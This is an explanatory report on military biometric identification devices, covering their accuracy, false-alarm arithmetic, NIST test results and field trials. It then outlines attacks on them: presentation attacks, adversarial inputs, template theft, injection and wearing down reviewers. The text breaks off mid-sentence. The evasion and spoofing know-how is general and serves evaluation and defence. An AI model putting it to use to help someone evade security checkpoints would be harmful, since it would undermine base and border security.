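# Attacks on Military Biometric Identification Devices, and the Accuracy and Robustness Required of Them for Internal Security

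## Military biometric devices and how they decide who someone is

Biometric recognition identifies people by measurable features of the body or behaviour, such as fingertip ridges, iris texture, face shape or voice. Armed forces use it where a name or paper document is not enough, such as at the gate of a base or in a detention camp. A sensor records the feature, software compares the recording with earlier ones, and somebody acts on the result.

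Much of this work is internal security, which means protecting bases, personnel and public order within territory that a state governs or controls. Soldiers, gendarmes, border guards or police carry it out, depending on the country. They use biometrics mainly to control access to bases, vet staff, run checkpoints, manage detention and guard borders.

While at war between 2008 and 2017, the US Department of Defense used biometrics to capture or kill 1,700 people and to refuse 92,000 access to bases, according to Government Accountability Office figures in the Congressional Research Service's *Biometric Technologies and Global Security* (2026). Vetting applies the same check earlier. After the 2019 shooting at Naval Air Station Pensacola in Florida, Congress required biometric vetting of foreign military students bound for the United States. In 2021, US teams screened evacuees from Kabul in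 intermediate countries before letting them travel on. The Army's biometrics programme manager described both efforts in GovCIO Media & Research's *An Army Biometrics Program That Helped Afghan Evacuees is Tackling JADC2 Challenges*.

Most public detail about the equipment comes from American forces abroad, especially in Iraq and Afghanistan. Their tasks resembled those of a domestic gendarmerie, but they often worked with poor communications and with people who had never been enrolled, so their experience applies only roughly to domestic use.

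A guard at a base gate and a soldier at a checkpoint put different questions to the software. Under the definitions in the ALSA Center's *Biometrics* (2014), a field manual that the US armed services share, the guard is doing verification: the visitor claims to be a certain employee, and the software compares the visitor's finger with that employee's enrolled record. The soldier is doing identification. The driver may claim nothing, or may lie, and the software searches a whole gallery of enrolled records for anyone who matches. A gallery of wanted people is a watchlist. Verification takes one comparison, while identification can take millions, and every extra comparison is another chance of a mistake. (The services issued a newer edition, ALSSA's *Multi-Service Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures for Tactical Employment of Biometrics* (2020), but restrict its distribution, so outsiders have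 only the 2014 text to go by.)

### The devices

The US Army built the Biometric Automated Toolset (BAT) in 1999 because troublesome locals barred from one American installation in the Balkans were moving on to the next, and the installations had no system for sharing warnings. BAT is a rugged laptop with a camera, a fingerprint reader and an iris scanner attached. By September 2007 US forces had deployed over 2,000 of these kits and made more than 560,000 enrolments with them, according to the Biometrics Task Force's *Biometric Automated Toolset (BAT) and Handheld Interagency Identity Detection Equipment (HIIDE)* (2007).

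A laptop with three peripherals is easier to use at a gatehouse than on patrol. The HIIDE put the same sensors into a one-kilogram device and checked people against a watchlist stored in its own memory. The Biometrics Task Force listed a planned total of 6,664 HIIDE devices, including some for ISAF, the NATO-led force in Afghanistan.

The SEEK II (Secure Electronic Enrollment Kit), a handheld of about 1.5 kilograms made by Cross Match, appeared around 2010. The U.S. Marine Corps (2011) tried ten of them in Afghanistan after concluding that BAT and HIIDE did not meet its needs on patrol. SEEK II took rolled fingerprints, captured both irises in bright sunlight and wrote its files in a standard format, so that a unit could send them straight to ABIS, the US military's central biometric database. *Cross Match Wins Major Order from US Army* (2011) reports that the Army bought SEEK IIs under the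 contract for BAT-A, its own version of BAT, so "BAT-A" in later Army texts can mean either a laptop kit or a handheld.

The Pentagon retired HIIDE in 2015, but the DoD Inspector General's *Evaluation of the Control and Accountability of DoD Biometric Data Collection Technologies* (2023) still lists BAT and SEEK among the devices in use. According to the same report, the Army had 3,930 biometric devices of all types on its inventory and the Navy had 465.

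Their replacements are mostly software. *SOCOM begins fielding new battlefield biometrics system* (Terrill, 2026) reports that US Special Operations Command adopted Identifi, a mobile app that handles fingerprints, faces, irises and voices, as a formal acquisition programme in May 2026. The maker's slides, Reveal Technology's *Small Business Success Story* (2024), describe an app that runs on any Android device, reads fingerprints without contact and matches without a network connection, but they give no error rates. Contactless reading replaces the scanner plate with a camera, so any test for false fingers that relied on touch must be replaced with one that doesn't.

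Irises are harder for a phone to capture. Specialised iris cameras light the eye with near-infrared, which brings out the iris's texture regardless of eye colour or daylight. Special Operations Command is still trying to find out whether the built-in cameras of ordinary phones can produce iris images good enough for ABIS; it estimates that images from 500 to 1,000 people would be enough to tell, according to Biometric Update's *USSOCOM seeks smartphone-based contactless iris biometrics for military ID*.

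The Army's own replacement is the Next Generation Biometric Collection Capability (NXGBCC). Its first unit, a military police battalion of the North Dakota National Guard, received it on 15 to 17 May 2026, according to *Next Generation Biometrics Fielding* (Nwagbara and Bortot, 2026). The system has a mobile kit, a laptop-based kit for fixed sites and a "local trusted source", a forward database with its own matching software. It adds voice to the fingerprints, irises and faces of the older kits. *Soldiers Experiment with Future Biometrics Collection Capability* (Bortot, 2024) reports that in an earlier trial nine soldiers with less than four hours of training found the devices easy to operate. The Army has published no accuracy data for NXGBCC, including error rates and matching thresholds, according to Biometric Update's *US Army begins fielding next-generation battlefield biometrics system*.

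Other states rely more on cameras that don't need the person's cooperation. According to *Biometric Standoff Detection* (Lietha, Kibodeaux and Motes, 2024), Israel catalogued the faces of Palestinians who lived in Gaza or crossed its borders, then used the catalogue to pick individuals out of crowds after the Hamas attacks of October 2023. The paper also describes reports that Russia used face recognition in 2022 to identify and detain people protesting against the war in Ukraine. Street cameras capture faces at uncontrolled angles and in uncontrolled light, without the second try that a soldier with a handheld device can ask for.

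### One encounter at a checkpoint

Suppose a military police soldier stops a driver who has no papers. The soldier presses the driver's fingers to the scanner, lines up the camera with the eyes and photographs the face. US doctrine prefers fingerprints rolled from side to side, because a rolled print covers more skin and is more likely to match a partial print from a bomb fragment or a door handle. In 2014, the ALSA Center warned against relying on the face alone.

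Next, software checks the quality of each recording and can request another attempt. ABIS staff reviewed over 800 field enrolments for a 2016 assessment by the Pentagon's operational test office. They found the fingerprints generally good enough for accurate matching, while iris and face images varied more, according to DOT&E's *NRTIO*. The office judged the data adequate overall because most matches rely on fingerprints. The field manual's list of persistent mistakes includes errors unrelated to blur, such as swapped hands and profile photographs labelled as frontal ones.

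The software then isolates the finger, iris or face from its background and extracts the features that distinguish one person from another. It stores these features as a numerical record called a template. A fingerprint template may be a few hundred bytes, far smaller than the original image.

Now comes the comparison. The matcher sets the driver's template against a stored one and computes a similarity score. Two recordings of the same finger never agree exactly, because skin dries out and people press at different angles, so the system needs a threshold, a score above which it declares a match. Take an invented scale from 0 to 100 with the threshold at 60. A score of 74 counts as a match and a score of 55 does not. If the operator raises the threshold to 80, the software will accept fewer strangers by mistake, but it will also miss this driver, even if the stored record really is the driver's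 own. (The 74 is not a 74 per cent chance of anything. It only ranks the pair against other pairs.)

Soldiers see the result as a simple signal that is easy to misread. In the system that GCN (2016) described, a green check meant a match and a red X meant no match. For soldiers training on HIIDE, by contrast, red marked a record coded as a potential threat and green marked a harmless one (Polk, 2010, *Handheld device helps Soldiers detect the enemy*). A match means only that the person is already in the database. Whether the person is a threat depends on the rest of the record, which might belong to a bomb-maker or to a cook who applied for work on a base.

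One person, or sometimes two, makes the final decision. An expert reviews inconclusive results, and examiners must confirm any match to a latent print, the kind a finger leaves on an object. The soldier then acts according to the person's tier on the watchlist. In 2007 the US watchlist listed 9,527 people as terrorists, of whom 1,153 were in the top tier, "detain if encountered".

### A list in the hand or a database overseas

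This sequence depends on which gallery the software searches. SEEK II could carry a watchlist of 40,000 people, while ABIS holds more than 13 million identities and 500,000 latent prints not yet matched to a person. In the 2011 pilot, the U.S. Marine Corps expected the central search to return an answer within 5 to 22 minutes, a long time to hold a car at a roadblock. In 2024, Bortot reported that it took about a minute with NXGBCC and a good connection.

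A device can search a locally stored list immediately and without a signal, but the list holds few records and goes out of date between updates. Special operations units in 2011 carried about 500 records on their SEEKs and received updates every two weeks. A person whom analysts added the day after an update could pass a checkpoint unrecognised for almost two weeks. The Marines wanted about 20,500 records and weekly updates.

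The military has also tried an intermediate option, a regional server that holds the records relevant to one theatre. US Central Command used one in the system called Near Real Time Identity Operations (NRTIO), because troops wanted a go or no-go answer faster than the three minutes that ABIS then took. The server gave a quick provisional match, which ABIS checked afterwards. The server had gone into operation without its complete dataset, and in the 2016 assessment it missed people on the watchlist. A wanted person whose record was missing from the server could go undetected without any disguise. The number of people missed is unclear, because Central Command kept the testers out of the theatre and most of the submissions were bulk uploads rather than live encounters, but DOT&E still called the match accuracy lower than acceptable.

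### Mistakes, and people who want them to happen

Biometric software can make two kinds of error. A false match attributes recordings of two different people to one person, and a false non-match fails to connect a person with their own record. The consequences depend on the task. At a base gate, a false match admits an outsider, and a false non-match keeps an employee out. At a checkpoint with a watchlist, soldiers may detain an innocent driver because of a false match, while a false non-match lets a wanted driver through. The gate and the checkpoint may therefore need different match thresholds.

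An attacker tries to cause one of these errors, either through impersonation, which means passing as someone else, or through evasion, which means avoiding recognition. An attacker who wants a privilege reserved for people on a list, such as entry to an ammunition store, has to resemble a particular person on it, while one who wants to get past a watchlist only has to resemble nobody on it. Adler, in *Biometric System Security*, judged evasion easier because the attacker need only change a feature enough to confuse the software, though he added that better algorithms had made simple disguises much less effective. A barred worker who applies for a job at another base under a new name is also attempting evasion, and needs no biometric forgery if the search fails to find the old record.

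The ordinary false match rate is a poor guide to how well a device resists attack, because it comes from comparing people who make no effort to deceive (Adler calls them "zero-effort" attackers). A system can have a very low false match rate and still accept a decent fake.

### Where an attacker can intervene

Computer scientists had known for years that biometrics could be doctored when an instructor told soldiers at Fort Stewart in 2010 that they "can't be doctored." *An Analysis of Minutiae Matching Strength* (Ratha, Connell and Bolle, 2001) outlined the security holes in a biometric authentication scheme, and Adler later examined such a system module by module. The following table roughly applies their approach to a military system and adds attacks on machine learning.

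| Point in the chain | What the attacker does |
|---|---|
| Sensor | Shows it a fake, a disguise or an altered body part (a presentation attack, or spoofing) |
| Matcher | Presents an input computed to produce a wrong answer (an adversarial example), or interferes with the software itself |
| Enrolment and training data | Enrols under a false identity, adds, alters or deletes templates, or corrupts the examples from which the software learns |
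| Device and link | Steals or tampers with the device, reads its stored data, or feeds in a false recording behind the sensor (an injection attack) |
| Human decision | Overloads or wears down the people who review the results |

Ratha and colleagues thought security was most pressing for unattended remote uses such as online shopping. At a military checkpoint, a soldier is present, so using a crude mask or a false fingertip is risky. But soldiers carry the equipment into places where an enemy can capture it, and some US devices have stored their data without encryption. Supervision at the sensor also does not help if a record was false from the start. Enrolment usually relies on a document to link a body to a name, and even a secure passport may have been issued on the basis of a birth certificate from a local office or a parish.

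Templates also need protection. Adler recounts that researchers have rebuilt fingerprints from templates well enough for matching software to accept them, although vendors long maintained that nobody could. An attacker who steals a gallery can therefore use it to impersonate people later, and those people cannot change their fingerprints as they would a password.

Engineers most easily leave the human reviewer off the system diagram. People who check alerts all day grow tired and bored. An attacker who can cause enough errors may not need to defeat the matcher, because the operators will stop trusting it and use a manual override, which is often easier to get around.

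## How accurate the devices are, and how errors grow in large searches

Good biometric software now makes very few mistakes in a single comparison when nobody is trying to deceive it. Mistakes are more likely in searches that involve millions of comparisons, and with pictures taken in poor conditions, such as through a windscreen at dusk. Most of the public measurements come from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which tests developers' software on images it does not share with them.

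### The error rates

In one-to-one checks, the false match rate (FMR) is the share of comparisons between different people that the software wrongly declares matches. The false non-match rate (FNMR) is the share of comparisons between a person and their own record that the software wrongly rejects.

Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* reports that Iris ID's face software had an FNMR of 1.08 per cent at an FMR of one in a million in one of NIST's tests on border photographs. It ranked 112th out of more than 350 entries. At those error rates, a gate used by 10,000 employees each morning would turn away about 108 of them at the first try. A stranger with a borrowed badge would get in about once in a million attempts, if the stranger made no effort to look like the badge's owner.

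Errors in a search of a whole gallery are counted per search, not per comparison. The false positive identification rate (FPIR) is the share of searches for people not in the gallery that return at least one match. The false negative identification rate (FNIR) is the share of searches for people in the gallery that fail to return their record. NIST (2021) writes both rates as functions of the gallery size and the threshold, and a vendor's figure for either rate is of little use without those two numbers.

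These rates can leave out people the device failed to record. The share of attempts that produce no usable recording is called the failure-to-capture rate. Suppose a camera fails to photograph 20 per cent of enrolled drivers and the software misses 1 per cent of the rest. The manufacturer can truthfully advertise a miss rate of 1 per cent, although the system recognises only about 79 per cent of enrolled drivers (0.80 × 0.99).

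By NIST's definitions, raising the threshold drives FMR and FPIR towards 0 and FNMR and FNIR towards 1. NIST's *Friction Ridge Image and Features (FRIF) Technology Evaluation (TE)* (2026) reports a test in which fingerprint software from the Japanese company NEC searched a gallery of 3 million using the four fingers of people's left hands. Raising the threshold from 489 to 747 cut the FPIR from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent and increased the FNIR from 0.16 per cent to 0.30 per cent. About 10,000 of the people searched for were in the gallery and about 20,000 were not, so the higher threshold removed about 180 false alarms and added about 14 misses, and whether that is worthwhile depends on who was missed.

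A threshold is meaningful only for a particular piece of software and kind of recording. When the same software searched with all ten fingers, it reached an FPIR of 0.1 per cent at a threshold of 435. An operator who used the same threshold for left hands alone would get more than ten times as many false alarms.

Investigators often set the threshold to zero, so the software lists the closest records, however poor the match, for a person to examine. The list always contains somebody, even if the person sought is not in the gallery. An automatic alarm at a gate needs a threshold, which can greatly reduce the share of searches that find the right person. With photographs from immigration kiosks, the Lithuanian company Neurotechnology's software put the right person at the top of the list in about 95 per cent of searches. That person's score cleared a threshold strict enough to hold the FPIR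 at 0.3 per cent in only 76 per cent of searches, according to Neurotechnology's *FRVT 1:N Identification*.

### From one comparison to 13 million

A comparison between two strangers goes right with probability 1 − FMR. If a gallery holds N records and the comparisons are independent, all N of them go right with probability (1 − FMR)^N. The chance of at least one false match is therefore

FPIR ≈ 1 − (1 − FMR)^N

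When N × FMR is well below 1, the result is close to N × FMR, so doubling the gallery roughly doubles the false alarms. The average number of false matches per search is N × FMR for a gallery of any size. The table applies an FMR of one in a million, the default in NIST's one-to-one face test, to galleries of the sizes that US forces and NIST have used.

| Gallery | Records | Average false matches per search | FPIR by the formula |
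|---|---|---|---|
| Special operations watchlist on a SEEK, 2011 | 500 | 0.0005 | 0.05% |
| Full SEEK II watchlist | 40,000 | 0.04 | 3.9% |
| NIST's usual face gallery | 1.6 million | 1.6 | 80% |
| ABIS | 13 million | 13 | over 99.999% |

With the short list, the software flags one innocent driver in 2,000. With the full list on the same device, it flags about one in 25, and a search of ABIS at the same threshold would return about 13 strangers for every driver. Only the size of the list differs between the rows, so a unit that loads a longer watchlist without changing the threshold will multiply its false alarms.

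A central database therefore needs a much stricter threshold. To keep the FPIR at 0.3 per cent across 13 million records, the FMR would have to fall to about one in 4.3 billion. Fingerprints make this easier because people have ten of them. If a stranger's left index finger matched a given record once in a million comparisons, and the right index finger did so independently, both would match once in a trillion. Face software has to reach the same FMR with a single image, which it can do only if the image is good.

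The formula assumes that the comparisons in a search are independent, which is not very accurate because they all use the same photograph. Somebody with a common sort of face, or a blurred picture, may resemble many records, while most people resemble none. For example, with a gallery of 1 million and an average FMR of one in a million, the formula gives an FPIR of 63 per cent. If a tenth of travellers have an FMR of ten in a million and everyone else's is practically zero, the average is still one false match per search, but only about 10 per cent of searches return anyone, because the false matches are concentrated on the same tenth of travellers. The formula would overstate how many people the guards stop, and it would not show that they keep stopping the same ones.

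The make-up of a gallery can raise the rate of false matches. NIST's large face searches compare people of all ages and both sexes with one another, and most of these pairs are easy to tell apart. A search for young men from one province in a watchlist of young men from the same province involves many more look-alikes, including brothers and cousins.

Some software searches without making N separate comparisons. The formula does not apply to it, and only one-to-many tests can establish its error rates, as NIST's *FRTE Demographics* points out. An army can use the formula with a vendor's FMR and the length of its own watchlist to get a first estimate of how many false alarms to expect, but it still has to run searches on a gallery like its own to find the actual number.

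### Why most alarms at a gate are false

In a hypothetical example, 10,000 people pass through a gate in a day, and 5 of them are on the watchlist. The camera and software have an FPIR of 0.3 per cent and an FNIR of 5 per cent. About 30 of the 9,995 people who are not wanted set off an alarm, as do 4.75 of the 5 who are, on average. The guards therefore get about 35 alarms, of which 14 per cent, or roughly one in seven, are correct.

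In general, if P people pass and W of them are on the watchlist,

share of alarms that are right = W(1 − FNIR) / [W(1 − FNIR) + (P − W) × FPIR]

The share of correct alarms is low because there are 1,999 other people for every wanted person, so even a small error rate can produce more false alarms than correct ones. Better detection would barely help, because even with an FNIR of zero, when the guards would catch all 5 wanted people, only one alarm in seven would be correct. Cutting the FPIR to 0.03 per cent would leave only 3 false alarms a day and make about 61 per cent of alarms correct if the FNIR stayed the same, though the stricter threshold would raise it somewhat. If only one wanted person came through each day, about one alarm in 33 would be correct at the original settings.

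An alarm with these odds is a good reason to ask someone for their fingerprints, but not to arrest them. A fingerprint check would clear nearly all of the 30 in a minute or two if the gate has a scanner and the watchlist includes fingerprints, though many entries may have only a photograph.

Guards deal with every false alarm, but they don't notice when the system misses a wanted person. Nearly all complaints about the system will therefore be that the threshold is too low, and a commander who responds only to complaints will keep raising it.

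### Results in NIST's tests

IDEMIA Public Security (2026), a supplier based in France, announced in August that its software had come first in NIST's search of a 12-million-person mugshot gallery. When the software compared border photographs with visa photographs, it made over 40 per cent fewer errors than the company's 2025 entry. The announcement gives rankings but no error rates. Neurotechnology's breakdown of NIST's results from March 2023 gives error rates for each type of picture. The best software has improved since then, so the differences between the rows of the table below are more useful than the error rates themselves. Every figure is an FNIR with the threshold set for an FPIR of 0.3 per cent.

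| Photographs compared | Gallery size | Best software | Neurotechnology's software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mugshots | 12 million | 0.12% | 0.65% |
| Mugshots | 1.6 million | 0.10% | 0.26% |
| Mugshots taken 12 or more years apart | 3 million | 0.20% | 2.86% |
| Cheap webcam and mugshot | 1.6 million | 0.65% | 1.82% |
| Side view and mugshot | 1.6 million | 5.89% | 16.00% |
| Border crossing and visa | 1.6 million | 0.16% | 0.72% |
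| Border crossings 10 or more years apart | 1.6 million | 1.23% | 6.82% |
| Immigration kiosk and visa | 1.6 million | 4.77% | 24.12% |

In the first two rows, the best software's miss rate rose only from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent when the database grew more than sevenfold. By the formula above, an FPIR of 0.3 per cent across 12 million records corresponds to an FMR of about one in 4 billion, so face software can achieve the strictness that ABIS would need if the photographs are mugshots.

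The best software missed about 30 times as many people at a kiosk as at a border crossing, even though most of the border pictures and all the kiosk pictures have the same resolution, 320 by 240 pixels. People at a kiosk look at a touchscreen below the camera, so their heads tilt down, sometimes by more than 45 degrees. The frame also cuts off tall people just above the eyes. A camera mounted over a gate will have much the same view of a person reading a phone.

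The last column shows buyers that a high mugshot ranking does not guarantee much about performance with a badly placed camera. Neurotechnology's entry ranked in the top 4 per cent of 341 submissions for frontal and profile mugshots, but it missed almost a quarter of people at the kiosk.

In its *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2020), NIST cautioned that the low error rates depend on photographing cooperative people with an attendant present, and that accuracy falls in other circumstances. NIST (2019) had attributed the remaining errors largely to ageing, facial injury and poor images. In at least 5 per cent of images, the scores of true and false matches overlapped so much that a person had to decide.

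NIST tests iris and fingerprint recognition separately. The iris figures below are for one algorithm that NIST reported on in May 2026, and the fingerprint figures are for NEC's software in June 2026.

| Recording | Gallery | FPIR | FNIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both irises | 500,000 people | 1% | 0.51% |
| Both irises | 500,000 people | 0.1% | 0.61% |
| One iris | 500,000 people | 1% | 1.2% |
| Both index fingers | 1.6 million people | 0.1% | 0.04% |
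| Four fingers, left hand | 3 million people | 0.1% | 0.30% |
| Four fingers, right hand | 3 million people | 0.1% | 0.17% |
| Four fingers of each hand | 3 million people | 0.1% | 0.04% |
| All ten fingers, pressed flat | 3 million people | 0.1% | 0.01% |

With irises, a threshold ten times as strict on false positives raised the miss rate by only 0.1 percentage points. Scores just under the threshold therefore account for only a minority of misses. According to NIST's *IREX 10*, most misses come from pictures in which the iris is barely visible because the person was blinking, moving or looking away. Discarding the worst 1 per cent of searches cut the misses by almost 20 per cent.

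For the same reason, adding the second eye reduces misses less than it would if the two eyes failed independently. If each eye failed independently in 1.2 per cent of searches, both would fail in about 0.014 per cent, but the measured rate is about 35 times that. A camera that photographs both eyes at nearly the same moment can catch the same blink in both. A second photograph a moment later should help more than a second eye, and a soldier with a handheld device can take one. Neurotechnology now leads all four categories of this test, according to Biometric Update's *Neurotechnology takes top spot in NIST iris recognition evaluation*. Even its software is more likely than not to miss the person when it gives an iris image the lowest quality score.

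In the fingerprint rows, NEC's software missed 30 times as many people when it searched with only the left hand as when it searched with all ten fingers. The search loses much of that accuracy if a driver has a bandaged hand or a soldier is too rushed to scan both hands.

The error rates at the bottom of the table are too small to rank the companies by. About 10,000 of the searches were for people in the gallery, so an FNIR of 0.01 per cent means one missed person. Neurotechnology's *FRIF TE E1N Evaluation* (2026) reports no errors in four of the experiments, which is only one fewer missed person. The test images are the same ones NIST used in 2012.

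US doctrine prefers rolled prints, but they have not produced lower error rates. Biometric Update's *Thales makes strong debut in NIST's FRIF fingerprint biometrics benchmark* reports that Thales, a French defence company, set the record for ten rolled fingers with software that failed to put the right person first in 0.28 per cent of searches. That test uses a different collection of prints and a larger gallery, so the result is not evidence against rolling.

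All these programs ran on servers, so the results are a fair guide to what a central database could achieve. A handheld that uses smaller templates and a matcher that needs less computing power may do worse. NEC's program took about 13 seconds on one processor core to search 1.6 million pairs of index fingers, and its template for a single finger took up nearly 5 kilobytes, compared with a few hundred bytes for a compact one. NIST has also found that the more accurate iris matchers tend to be slower. Buyers should ask for a test of the version that runs on the device.

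### Cars, crowds and long distances

NIST's tests start with existing photographs, but in the field, taking the photograph can be the hardest part. US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) found this over 152 days from September 2021, when it photographed people in cars as they approached the inspection booths at the Anzalduas bridge in Texas. The software compared each face with the photograph on file for the person's travel document, which is verification and therefore easier than identification.

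According to CBP's *Anzalduas Technology Demonstration* (2022), the cameras at first photographed only 42 per cent of the occupants, and 76 per cent after repeated adjustments. About 81 per cent of the photographs were of good enough quality, and among those the match rate rose from 93.6 to 99.2 per cent. If these rates can be multiplied together, the system was confirming the identity of about 61 in every 100 occupants by the end of the trial. It missed nearly all of the other 39 because the cameras took no usable picture of them.

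The cameras photographed everyone when nothing blocked the view, but it was difficult to get a clear view of people in a moving car, by day or at night. White lamps would have helped, but they distract drivers. At a military checkpoint, a wanted man may therefore gain more from sitting in the back seat than from any disguise. The obvious remedy is to ask people to wind down the window or get out, but this takes time.

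Pedestrians are easier to identify, but still difficult. In an early CBP trial of face and iris recognition at an outdoor crossing, the agency found the matching unsatisfactory, according to Biometric Update's *Internal CBP document shows matches in initial biometric pedestrian border checks*. The people caused CBP more trouble than the outdoor environment did. CBP could not find out why recognition had failed in particular cases, because the vendor's technology was proprietary. A defence buyer who signs the same kind of contract will be unable to find out why a device missed a suspect.

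The newest trial took place in spring 2026 at the Progreso bridge, also in Texas, where the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) photographed pedestrians as they walked out of the country. The vendors mounted cameras at several heights, for tall and short people, and added lamps after dark. Their software tracked each pedestrian and selected images suitable for matching, despite hats, sunglasses and umbrellas. *DHS Tests Facial Biometrics for Pedestrian Border Exit* (Edwards, 2026) reports that CBP's biometrics director said image capture had exceeded expectations by day and night. DHS has published neither capture rates nor match rates, so outsiders cannot tell how much the technology has improved since Anzalduas. The setup also favoured success, because DHS chose three systems from the best performers among six companies invited to a first demonstration, and let the vendors practise on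 a replica of the crossing.

In an earlier experiment, in 2022, DHS had 575 volunteers walk through a checkpoint past four camera systems and ran the pictures through ten matching algorithms. Of the 40 combinations, 17 reached the department's target for correct identifications, Defense Daily reports. Buyers should therefore test the camera and algorithm together.

Accuracy is higher when people stop and face the camera. DHS systems in regular use, such as identity checks on travellers at ports of entry, worked more than 99 per cent of the time on average, according to ExecutiveGov's *Report Details Accuracy, Reliability of DHS Facial Recognition Tech*. A staffed base gate can be set up to resemble these checks, but a camera watching a crowd or a fence line cannot. The US Government Accountability Office's *Biometric Identification Technologies* (2024) concluded that accuracy had improved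 in laboratory research, particularly for faces, but that gaps remained in understanding real-world performance.

With a given lens, a face twice as far away covers half as many pixels in each direction. A camera that captures 100 pixels across a face at 10 metres captures only 10 at 100 metres, too few to show much more than the outline. A longer lens restores the pixels, but it also magnifies any shaking of the mount, gathers less light per pixel and covers less of the scene.

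Over hundreds of metres, warm air rising from the ground bends light unevenly, so parts of the face shift and blur separately from one frame to the next. No lens corrects for this, but software can pick the clearest frames from a video or merge several. Software that sharpens a face too much may add detail that the person does not have.

The BRIAR programme (Biometric Recognition and Identification at Altitude and Range), set up by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, aims to recognise people from up to about a kilometre away and from steep angles, such as those of a drone or a tower. Because the face may be unreadable, the researchers combine facial recognition with measurements of body shape and gait. These change more easily than a face does. A heavy coat alters a person's apparent shape, and a rucksack or a sore foot alters their gait. It is reasonable to use such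 a system to decide whom to look at more closely, but there is little public evidence that it could support a decision to detain.

The Pentagon is also researching tools that would work in low light or when something obscures the person, and laser techniques with a range of about 200 metres, according to the Congressional Research Service's 2026 report.

Manual work wears down fingerprint ridges, dry skin leaves gaps in them, and dirt or sweat fills the valleys between them. Each of these removes features the software could compare, so match scores fall and false non-matches rise. This affects farmers, builders and mechanics more than office workers, and many people who pass through a rural checkpoint will do manual work. Wiping the finger and the scanner helps, as does enrolling all ten fingers, because the software can then use whichever ones are in good condition.

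The webcam row in NIST's face results is the nearest comparison for phone cameras. Those pictures were taken with an inexpensive camera, often against bright or changing light, and they raised the best software's miss rate from 0.10 to 0.65 per cent. A modern phone has a better lens and many more pixels than that webcam, but these give it no advantage when the sun is behind the subject.

Devices use image quality scores to decide whether to ask for another attempt. The IREX figures show that these scores are useful for irises, but for faces they have become less reliable as matchers have improved. *Better face recognition exposes limits of image quality scores* (Singal, 2026) reports that in tests by NIST, DHS and the UN refugee agency, a poor score did not always predict a failed match. A checkpoint with an old quality filter may be delaying people to retake photographs that its matcher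 could have used.

### Differences between groups of people

Error rates also vary between demographic groups. In its 2026 report, the Congressional Research Service warns that some face recognition software makes more mistakes with women, older people and people with darker skin. It adds that the most accurate algorithms show very small differences between groups in NIST's latest testing, according to Biometric Update's *Biometrics in warfare, surveillance raise new oversight challenges*.

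NIST's 2019 study found differences between demographic groups in most algorithms. In one part of the study, NIST set the threshold to give white men a chosen FPIR, then measured the FPIR for other groups at the same threshold. In searches of 1.6 million FBI mugshots, African American women had higher rates of false positives. *New NIST Study Evaluates Effects of Race, Age, Sex on Face Recognition* (Price, 2019) reports that not every algorithm had this fault, and that those that treated groups most equally were also among the most accurate.

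Misses and false matches have different causes, and a user can reduce only misses on the spot. Misses depend heavily on photography. The miss rate rises for people with dark skin when the camera underexposes them, for people with pale skin when it overexposes them, and for short or tall people when a camera at a fixed height photographs them from above or below. Better lighting and an adjustable mount will help. NIST explains that false match rates differ between groups even when every photograph is excellent, because some algorithms give higher similarity scores to pairs of strangers from one group than from another. That can happen when the developer trained the software on too few faces from the first group. Switching to a different algorithm might fix this.

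A large search magnifies such a difference. Suppose the software has an FMR of one in a million overall and five in a million for one ethnic group. With a 500-record watchlist drawn from that group, its members would set off false alarms in 0.25 per cent of searches instead of 0.05 per cent, a difference few guards would notice. With 40,000 records, the rate would be 18 per cent instead of 4 per cent. In a province where the group makes up most of both the population and the watchlist, soldiers would stop nearly one innocent person in five.

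This matters more for internal security than the American debate might suggest. NIST's summary tables compare people by sex, age group and five broad regions of birth. A gendarmerie may work among a minority that none of these regions describes well and that is scarce in training data. A small difference in accuracy between East Africans and East Europeans is encouraging, but it does not show that the algorithm will work equally well on, for example, a mountain people of a few hundred thousand. The buyer also has to know which algorithm and version the device uses.

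### When the wrong person matches

Armed forces rarely publish their mistakes, and most known cases come from journalists and official inquiries. In 2024 Israeli intelligence officers told the New York Times that the army's face recognition system in Gaza had wrongly flagged some civilians as wanted Hamas militants. The software had trouble with grainy footage and partly hidden faces, as one would expect from the kiosk and side-view results. How often the system wrongly flagged civilians is not publicly known.

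The best-documented error in a terrorism case is the FBI's misidentification of a fingerprint after the Madrid train bombings of March 2004. Spanish police found a partial print on a bag of detonators and sent an image of it to the FBI, whose software searched the national database and returned 20 candidates. One was Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon who had nothing to do with the attack. FBI examiners compared the prints by eye and declared that the one on the bag was his. He spent two weeks in custody before Spanish police matched the print to an Algerian man.

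The software had worked as intended, listing the closest prints it could find. But the closest wrong print among tens of millions resembles the right one far more than the closest among a few thousand, so examiners checking the results of a large search face the hardest comparisons they are likely to see. The FBI had relied on second and third opinions to catch such errors, but the examiners who gave them knew that a colleague had already declared a match.

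## Attacks at the sensor: fake fingerprints, masks, altered eyes and cloned voices

In a presentation attack, someone tries to deceive the sensor, either to impersonate another person or to evade recognition. An attacker might present a copy of an employee's fingerprint to impersonate that employee, or scar their own fingertip to evade recognition. The Mayfield case was not such an attack, because nobody was trying to deceive the FBI examiners who wrongly matched Brandon Mayfield to the Madrid print.

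A more accurate matcher does little to stop a good copy, because a sharp photograph of an employee is similar to the employee's record. Presentation attack detection (PAD) is separate hardware or software designed to distinguish an attack from a genuine presentation.

The international standard defines an attack partly by the intention to interfere with the system's policy. A farmer with worn fingerprint ridges or a patient with a diseased eye is therefore not an attacker, but presentation attack detection (PAD) relies only on measurements of skin, light and sound, so it will stop some of these people too.

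### How often an attack succeeds

Testers judge presentation attack detection (PAD) by two error rates. The attack presentation classification error rate (APCER) is the share of attacks of one type that PAD accepts as genuine. The bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER) is the share of genuine presentations that it rejects as attacks. Changing the detection threshold lowers one rate and raises the other. Ngan, Grother and Hom (2023), in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10*, advise keeping BPCER low where attacks are rare and queues matter, as at automated border gates, and keeping APCER low where a successful fraud is costly, as with bank accounts. A low APCER is also the more important of the two at an ammunition store, where a successful fraud could do serious harm.

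APCER measures errors for one type of attack at a time because an average across all types can hide a weakness against one of them. A detector that catches all of 900 printed photographs and misses all of 100 masks has missed only 10 per cent of attacks overall, but an attacker with a mask gets past it every time.

An impersonator also has to get past the matcher. The impostor attack presentation accept rate (IAPAR) is the share of impersonation attacks that beat both. Suppose PAD misses 5 per cent of fakes, and 60 per cent of those match the victim's record:

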